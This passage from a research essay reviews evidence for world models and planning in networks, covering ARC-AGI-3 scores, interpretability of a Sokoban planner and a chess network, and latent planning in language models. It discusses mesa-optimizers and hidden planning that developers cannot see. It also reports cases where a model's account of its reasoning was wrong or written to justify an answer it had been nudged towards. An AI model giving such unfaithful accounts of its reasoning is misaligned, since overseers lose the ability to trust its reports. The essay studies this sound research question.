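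The theorem also gives no information about what an agent wants, because the questioner supplies the goals. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions while taking every goal from its user. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning, which works out a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method works out the world model from a policy and its goals.

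Finally, the theorem is about many goals in one unchanging environment, whereas Ruthenis's network keeps encountering new environments. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Adapting to changes requires more knowledge than acting in an unchanging environment. Suppose two lights always come on together because one controls the other. To turn the lights on, an agent needs to have learned only that they come on together. If someone might disconnect one of them, the agent also needs to have learned which light controls the other.

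Neither result shows that a network must contain a learning process. If training covers every change the agent will meet, the network could store all the necessary knowledge in advance. The agent must learn when the environment has rules it could not have known beforehand.

### Which environments favour world models

The theorem concerns agents that are already competent. Ruthenis asks what would lead training to produce a world model. He assumes that an action that works in one situation is more likely to work in another if the two are similar. A network can store only a limited number of responses, so it does well without a world model if most new situations are close enough to ones it has stored responses for. Otherwise, it has to work out what situation it is in and find a suitable response.

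Suppose ten features describe a platform level and each can take ten values, which gives 10 billion possible levels. A network that stores a million responses can cover at most 0.9% of them if each response still works after any one feature changes. If each still works after any three features change, a million responses could in principle cover them all.

How far responses carry over depends on what counts as similar. Changing the background colour alters almost every pixel on the screen but requires no change in behaviour, while moving one row of spikes can make the usual jump fatal. Ruthenis says he doesn't know how to define a suitable measure of similarity. He also doesn't conclude that the network must search for actions that achieve a goal, because once it has identified the situation, it might compute a response much as a calculator does.

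*Convergence Towards World-Models* gives a reason to expect broad world models. The further an action is from the reward it affects, the more other variables can interfere. If three variables influence each variable, a result could depend on as many as 243 variables five steps earlier, although many of these influences may cancel out. Ruthenis also argues that a system that doesn't know what its reward depends on should learn every regularity it can, because any of them might matter.

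This last step is doubtful for a network trained only on reward, because gradient descent doesn't select for knowledge that might only become useful later. If clouds in the background never affect the coin, training is unlikely to make the network model them. The argument works better for language models, because almost any regularity in the world helps to predict some piece of text. Their world models may therefore be broad before they learn to pursue any goal.

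### Games without instructions

The theorem and Ruthenis's argument both concern idealized agents. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), tests how well real systems adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, much as in Ruthenis's third step. The official scores come from private games that differ from the published ones.

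The score for each level depends on how many moves the system makes compared with a typical successful human player:

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

A system that needs 20 moves where a person needs 10 scores 25%. Scores can go slightly above 100%, and later levels count for more. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

In March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%. The test stops a system after about five times as many moves as a person needs. A system that solved every level just before this limit would score about 4%, so these models must have failed most levels rather than solved them slowly.

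Some of this failure came from how the models were connected to the games. When researchers rewrote the logic of five of the published games as short strings of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level without being told the rules, according to *DiG-bench* (2026). The translation was not exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. *Twin* (2026) reports that another leading model scored 7.8% when it played directly and 61.1% with an ordinary coding scaffold. OpenAI tripled its GPT-5.6 model's score by letting it keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

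Newer models made much larger gains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. On a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November. That score was on the adapted set-up. On the standard one, the model scored 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

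The gap of about 30 points shows how much adaptation depends on memory. The same model played in both set-ups, and the main difference was what it could carry from one move to the next. Faisal reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% on an adapted set-up and 49.8% on the standard one.

Much of this memory can be stored outside the network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. The system tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can consult after the earlier moves have dropped out of its context. Its method of learning comes from the network, but it keeps much of what it has learned in the files. So Ruthenis is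 right that a general system needs to learn while it runs, at least in games like these, but the learning doesn't have to happen entirely inside the network.

These results are strong evidence that current systems can learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people, but weaker evidence that they can master any environment. The games are small, wait for the player to move, and use only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics. Developers have also known the format since March, and practice on similar games could help. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that similar practice helped with previous versions of the test. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used those versions' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that newer models may have seen the published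 games in training. Testing on private games reduces that risk, but not the advantage of practice on similar ones.

The scores also can't show how a model wins. A model could score 100% by using a planner that grew out of heuristics, or by copying the way people investigate a new game and becoming very good at it. Winning doesn't show that a model has goals of its own either, because the original instructions supplied the goal: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model still had to discover what winning meant.

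ARC Prize found that, in its notes, GPT-6 Astra described the games in compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the current state and plan its moves. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees this as support for his long-held view that AI needs symbolic world models, but adds that little is known about how the system works or how robust this ability is.

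A written world model is better evidence than a score, because it contains specific predictions that someone can check. But a model could write down accurate rules and still choose its moves in some other way. To test this, researchers could change one rule in the notes and see whether the model's next moves change to match. This would work best on the standard set-up, because the adapted one also preserves reasoning that outside researchers can't read or edit.

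## Evidence of planning in networks trained to play games

Researchers can examine a small game-playing network much more closely than they can examine GPT-6 Astra, and in a few cases they have worked out how the network chooses its moves. The best-studied network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which choosing moves by reflex often fails. The network's designers gave it no planner and no world model and trained it only by reward, so it comes close to the situation Ruthenis imagines.

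### Sokoban and thinking time

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there. A box on the nearest target may also block the only way to another target. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area. The player gains 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, but loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

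Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network whose memory has the same shape as the board. In the version later researchers examined, each of three layers stores a set of numbers for every square and updates each set using the numbers for that square and its neighbours and a summary of the whole board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory for the next move.

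After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. An architecture with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves solved 84%. The network lost only 3.5% of its performance when tested with seven boxes after training with only four.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, to learn from a modest amount of data, and to do better with more time to think. To test whether extra time helped, they made the trained network wait up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it could keep computing while the board stayed the same. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

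The trained network also takes extra time to compute before acting. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that it sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps first removed about 75% of these early circles. In other versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, waiting replaced much of the circling. Training apparently reinforced these delays because waiting before an irreversible push gained more reward than it lost.

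None of this proves that the network plans. A network that only reacted to the board, in complicated ways, would also benefit from waiting if it needed several steps to spread information across the board.

### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence.

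For the first condition, they trained probes to predict from the network's memory whether the player would later step onto each square, and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. For upward pushes, a probe given the memory of a 3-by-3 patch scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means no missed pushes and no false alarms. A similar probe given only the board scored 0.40. The first probe was therefore reading information already in the network rather than inferring it from the position of the boxes.

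Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes of the network for the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan is more like a map of the board with directions attached to squares.

Some of the evidence for evaluation comes from changes in the arrows. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route that pushed a box through a corridor. This would have blocked the player's way, and within a few rounds of computation the network replaced the route with a longer one that worked. In another set of levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that had a second box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 4, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14.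 A search that spreads along the corridor would show this pattern, because a longer corridor takes more time to cover.

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed what the player did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. Each probe had learned a direction in the network's activations that represented "never" or a particular arrow. They added the "never" direction along the short route and an arrow direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the final layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

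Marking squares "never" might act like a wall, and the interventions succeeded less often without those marks. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The network failed 200 levels, most of which it could solve with extra thinking time. Adding one or two of the arrows it would have needed that time to find let it solve many of these levels immediately.

The network is also easier to steer on handmade levels than on ordinary ones. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) changed the direction of a box as intended in 49% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when a case counted as a success if at least one of the three other directions worked. If they stopped intervening partway through a bad plan, the network usually found and followed a better one.

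### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures rose together. The ability to improve a plan during the thinking steps appeared at about the same time.

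One would expect this if the arrows were part of a planning process. A correlation across copies of a single network is weak evidence by itself, because many things improve during early training, but the interventions support the same conclusion.

According to the study's appendices, the plan representations largely emerged near the start of training and improved slightly over the rest of it. In the 2024 study, which trained a network for 2 billion steps, most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million. The benefit grew a little until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to decide for itself when to stop and think.

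Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, followed one part of the planner more closely. In the finished network, the possible directions for a box compete. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, so that one wins. If s is the average strength of the connections from a direction to itself, and c is the average strength of those between different directions, their measure of this competition is

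(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

It rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a rapid phase transition.

The measure makes the change look more sudden than it may have been. If s is −0.001 and c is 0.001, the result is −1. Moving each weight by only 0.002, so that s is 0.001 and c is −0.001, changes the result to +1. The formula reflects whether each connection is positive or negative, but not how strong it is. The connections kept growing stronger long after 19 million steps, and s eventually reached about 0.5 and c about −0.2. These measurements fit a planner that develops through many small changes and starts to matter early.

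Nineteen million steps is early only relative to the full training run. An attempt at a level lasts at most about 120 steps, so the network had made at least 158,000 attempts by then. Nobody has published a comparable account of what the network was doing during the first few thousand attempts.

### How the Sokoban planner works

Probes can pick up information that merely accompanies the plan, so Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the network's memory and weights directly. The memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. They found that 59 of these store future moves, and called them path channels. If a channel for "box right" has a high value at some square, the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

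A simplified level shows how the network fills in these channels. A is the player, B is the box, T is the target and # is a wall. An arrow marks the direction in which the network plans to push the box off a square, and a plus sign marks a square where "right" and "down" are both active.

```
Level           Paths extend    Dead end removed
# # # # # # #   # # # # # # #   # # # # # # #
# . . . . . #   # . . . . . #   # . . . . . #
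# A B . . . #   # A → + → → #   # A → ↓ . . #
# # # . # # #   # # # ↓ # # #   # # # ↓ # # #
# # # T # # #   # # # T # # #   # # # T # # #
# # # # # # #   # # # # # # #   # # # # # # #
```

1. The network detects the box and the target in the image and activates path channels next to them. This starts one path at the box and another at the target.
2. Small tables of weights, called kernels, extend each path by one square at a time. The path from the box grows forwards to the right. The path from the target grows backwards, so the network adds the last push first. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, which is why the first path continues past the gap.
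3. The path to the right reaches a wall. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the same kernels carry these values back along the path, erasing the arrows that led to the dead end.
4. At the square marked with a plus sign, "down" is now stronger than "right" and suppresses it. The two paths have joined, and the box has a complete route.
5. Other channels work out where the player has to stand for each push and pass on the next step.

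The network can also plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

To test how much the network relies on this memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the solve rate by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

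Researchers separately tested how the network prunes dead ends. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, such changes stopped the network from discarding a path in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. This is the best evidence that the network evaluates its plans, since changing what it predicts about a square changes which plan it keeps.

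The kernels contain part of a world model, because they represent where a box ends up after each push. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Whether the planner has its own objective

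Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They base this on a small difference between what the network selects for and what training rewarded. Each step reduced the reward, so training favored shorter routes. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It appears to select whichever route is completed first, which in normal play is usually the shortest.

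The claim is reasonable but not certain under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. In 2024, Taufeeque's group looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best. The later work did find competing routes active at the same time, but the network chooses between them by the strength of the arrows, which serve as both plan and score. Choosing the longer route may be a flaw in the search rather than a sign of a different goal.

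The objective is also closely tied to the planner. A general-purpose search could be given other goals, such as lining the boxes up against a wall. In this network, the weights make paths start at boxes and targets, and nobody has shown that it can plan for anything else.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess provides evidence from a much larger network that researchers didn't build for an experiment. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network that suggests moves, without the search. This network has 109 million weights and represents each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model represents words.

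In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead would consider h4 before moving the knight. To test whether the chess network does this, Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of a position and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network while it processed the original position. Replacing a middle layer's activations for the square where White's second move would land typically reduced the odds the network gave the correct first move by a factor of about 6.6, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The same intervention on the most influential unrelated square had a much smaller effect.

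Researchers also found a component of the network that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, substantially reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read White's second move from the network with 92% accuracy.

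Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely. They started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) confirmed in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network's look-ahead depends heavily on the position. Cruz also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers more than one line of play.

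This network learned from a planner. During training, a tree search explored each position, and the network learned to predict which moves the search had examined most. Its look-ahead could therefore be a compressed copy of the search. The result shows that a network can do some of the search's work in a single pass, but the Sokoban network is better evidence that reward alone can produce planning.

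### When heuristics overrule look-ahead

The chess network provides better evidence about whether planning controls what a network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the network's final move was different. Some of these puzzles were checkmates in two moves.

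The network still looked ahead in these failed puzzles. The same squares mattered as in the puzzles it solved, and probes could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead of the correct one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats just before the final layers, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

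To check whether training had rewarded caution in positions like these, the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the puzzles. On average, the search put 93% of its weight on the correct move, so training would have rewarded the sacrifice if these positions had come up. The habit of playing safe is probably useful in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change, which removes some of this caution, let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before.

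Leela's network is extremely strong and heavily trained, yet its heuristics can still override a correct calculation. This is closer to the shard theorists' picture than to Ruthenis's expectation that the planner will end up in control. It doesn't refute Ruthenis, though, because the network's look-ahead may be too limited to justify giving it control.

### How far the results extend

The Sokoban network has no built-in planner, but its design makes this kind of planning easy to learn. A route on the board is a chain of neighbouring squares, and the network updates each square from its neighbours. Guez and colleagues also tried a recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory. It solved only 74% of the levels, and a network of this type gained nothing from extra thinking time.

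The exact design is not essential. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of the network that passes through its layers only once per move. They found preliminary signs in a more common type of image-processing network with no memory between moves, and in a network trained to play a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

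The Sokoban planner can handle levels very different from those it trained on, but only within Sokoban. It adjusts when researchers add boxes or make walls appear partway through a level. On very large boards, its paths fade before they join up, but strengthening the connections that maintain them lets it solve some 40-by-40 levels. However, the effects of a push are fixed in its weights. If boxes slid until they hit something, its kernels would make the wrong predictions, and these studies give no evidence that it could learn the new rule while playing.

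The results support two of Ruthenis's milestones. They support rehearsal on a world model, because the network works out pushes before making them, and changing its representation of a wall changes its plan. They also support the planning loop, because the network represents alternative routes and revises them for the level it is playing. They provide little or no evidence for the other four.

In Ruthenis's story, the planning loop comes after the network has learned to handle changing rules. The Sokoban network developed a planning loop early in training, in a game whose rules never change. Highly varied levels and irreversible mistakes seem to have been enough. Planning may therefore be easier to reach than his sequence suggests, at least in a narrow form, and it can exist without the broader abilities he expects to come with it.

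The Sokoban planner also supports his idea that agency consists of many small heuristics. Each kernel is a simple local rule, such as "if the path goes right here, extend it one square to the right", and the network plans by applying these rules repeatedly. This also fits Turner's suggestion that search develops out of the heuristics themselves, since the network has no separate planner that took over from the heuristics.

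Researchers don't yet know whether planning replaced earlier reactions, because the training studies measured how planning grew and not what controlled the player's moves before it. They could find out by erasing the path channels' memory in copies of the network from successive stages of training. If this hurt the performance of later copies much more than that of early ones, which lost little, even on levels the early copies could already solve, planning would have taken over work that simpler reactions used to do.

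## Evidence of planning in language models

The Sokoban network outputs only moves, so all its planning has to happen in its activations. A language model can also run a planning loop in its text, where anyone can read it. Latent planning happens in a model's activations without appearing in its text. If models do much of it, developers can't count on seeing plans and correcting them like any other behaviour, which Schmied hopes they can do.

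A model's description of how it works can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

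Sometimes a model's written reasoning is itself the product of a hidden plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases the model must already have been leaning towards the answer when it wrote the steps that supposedly led to it.

### Why reading a future word is not enough

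A probe can often use a model's activations to predict a word that the model won't write until later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why this doesn't prove planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its output many numbers ahead, even though the model only has to add 2 each time. Activations can also contain information that the model never uses.

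Hanna and Ameisen tested this with short stories. Several models read a story's first sentence and added a second one that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the story switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The words before the animal didn't point to a particular one either, since almost any animal could follow "a small, curious". The models may also have held the information at other positions, since the replacement covered only one, but the probe was a poor guide to what information they were using.

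Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning for a word only if its internal representation of the word has two effects. It must cause the model to write the word later, which they call forward planning, and to write a lead-up that suits the word, which they call backward planning. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

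These conditions are weaker than the ones Bush and colleagues applied to the Sokoban network. A model could meet them by settling on one word and writing towards it, without comparing alternatives or predicting where each would lead.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write rhyming lines word by word, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how the model produced this line, they used an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to be active for one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound.

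At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then strengthened features for making comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. Suppressing them at other positions had no effect.

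The researchers also inserted their own target word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". When the researchers inserted "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and when they inserted "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", so the inserted target overrode the rhyme.

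This is good evidence for both conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may not always plan. The model had two candidate words for the carrot poem, but the experiment doesn't show whether it compared the lines they would lead to. Other researchers can't repeat the work because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights.

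### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in five models from the openly available Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their simplest task requires looking only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant".

Pretraining rewards this kind of foresight. "An" was the right choice in 23% of the 458 examples. A model that predicts "an" from this frequency alone gives it a probability of 23%, and its loss is 1.47 when "an" comes next. If the model gives a 90% probability to "accountant" as the word after the article, it can also give "an" a probability of 90%, and the loss falls to 0.11.

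The two smallest models nevertheless chose "a" every time, which was right in 77% of the examples. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights did progressively better on the "an" examples, and only the largest model got more than 80% of them right. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had the necessary knowledge. In a task about animals that leave one by one, they did the subtraction correctly and then wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The size a model needed also depended on the task. The model with 8 billion weights could choose reliably between "is" and "are", but no model got more than about 60% of the feminine nouns right in a Spanish version with "el" and "la".

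In the largest model, features for accounting are active at the word "is" and strengthen other features that make "an" more likely. Setting such features to zero made the model worse at the "an" examples it had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in examples where a model had got it wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". The model apparently writes "a" by default, so planning matters when the right answer is "an".

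The boost also worked in the two mid-sized models, so they have at least part of the mechanism. Many more planning features were active when these models answered an "an" example correctly than when they failed. The two smallest models seldom had any active planning features.

The feature for "accountant" might instead be tied directly to "an" because the words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. Holding them fixed made the effect much weaker, so a good part of the influence must pass through separate features for choosing the article. They found something similar in Chinese, which puts a measure word suited to the noun between a number and the noun. Swapping the planned noun changed the measure word to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

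### Looking further ahead in couplets

Looking one word ahead takes much less planning than choosing a rhyme before writing a line. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 opening lines, the largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. For "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath", it wrote "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death". But it usually showed little sign of a target rhyme when it began such lines. It picked up the sound it had to match only towards the end, when features for an approaching line ending directed its attention back to the first line.

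Hanna and Ameisen tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in between also changed, but the changes didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word of each line and had the model supply it again while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about as often after the original words as after the altered ones, so there was little backward planning.

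Short phrases were a partial exception. A feature for "night" was sometimes active before the 14-billion-weight model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in unrelated children's stories, the model occasionally built a phrase around the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". But it produced the word, stayed coherent and adapted the lead-up in only about 10% of cases.

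Maar and colleagues give a more positive picture, based on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including some of the same Qwen models. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activations for "pain" lines − average activations for "sick" lines)

and added v to the model's activations at the end of the first line. This usually changed the rhyme, and often the wording before it. In one poem, a model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. The researchers then removed the opening line and the final word and let the model complete what was left. In every model, the intended rhyme came back more often than chance. Steering a model towards a different noun in its answer to a question also changed the article before the noun, in all 23 models.

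The two studies used different standards. Maar and colleagues tested whether the lead-up makes the rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a lead-up written for a new rhyme suits that rhyme better than the original lead-up did. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search also missed many rhyme features, so their intervention may have changed only part of a plan. Both studies found weaker planning in smaller models.

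### Where a model keeps the rhyme

The result from the 23 models could also be explained without planning. The steering worked most reliably on the last word of the first line, which already contains the rhyme sound, so changing that word's activations may have much the same effect as changing the word itself. A model can produce a rhyme by attending to that word when the rhyme is needed, without having selected one in advance. A rhyme that is stored at the line break and guides the writing would be better evidence of a plan, because the line break has no sound of its own.

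In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this kind of planning in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They trained probes at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight words or pieces of words later. In ordinary text, a probe predicting that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets it did much better. Probes at the line break also outperformed probes at the next position, by a gap that grew with model size. In Gemma-3 the gap rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In the other two families it was clear only in the largest models.

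Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. One prompt ended its first line with "a sudden sense of fright" and another with "a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activations at the line break from the second prompt into the first and counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". Across five such pairs, copying at the best layer, the 33rd of 62, redirected 63% of Gemma-3-27B's lines to the new rhyme. It had almost no effect in any other model. Copying the activations at the last word instead worked well in most models, including 86% of the time in the largest Llama model, so the rhyme in those models still depended on the word itself.

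In Gemma-3-27B, changing the last word stops having much effect around layer 30, and changing the line break starts to have one. Five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, account for about 90% of the effect at the line break.

The 63% is a rough figure because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or does so only when someone puts a different rhyme there. But their result shows how misleading a probe can be, because it could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models even though those models made no detectable use of it. They may still have planned, since a transformer can look back at any earlier word and so may not need to store the rhyme separately.

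### An agent's map and its moves

Choosing rhymes and articles is at best a small part of what an agent does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moves through a grid to a goal square. The model receives the whole grid as text, writes out its reasoning and then chooses one step. In the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, 97% of its steps were on a shortest route, compared with 79% in grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

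When the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way, it reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes led it away from the goal in its instructions.

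A probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid from the model's activations before the model started reasoning. It identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly, placing the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average but often missing walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were among the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

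That inference needs some caution. Usually one or two of the four directions are best, so a random step would fit any given map between a quarter and half of the time. About 87% of the model's steps fitted the real grid, slightly more than fitted the reconstructed one, so the probe's map is at best an imprecise version of whatever the model uses.

The researchers also tried to read the model's next ten steps from its activations. Their best decoder got the first step right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards. For the first five steps together, activations from before the reasoning gave better results, with 7.3% of sequences entirely right. Guessing among all four directions would succeed 0.1% of the time. A stricter baseline, guessing only between down and right when the goal lies that way, could succeed about 3%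 of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain the general direction of the goal and perhaps a rough route, but not a detailed plan.

The probes also read the map less accurately after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. One explanation is that the model does much of its route-finding in the text and then needs to keep only the next step. The study doesn't establish that the map or the plan causes the model's choices. Replacing activations changed the model's steps only when done in every layer at once, and had no effect at the positions where the probes had read the map. By Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, these results are not yet evidence of latent planning.

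### Hard problems without written reasoning

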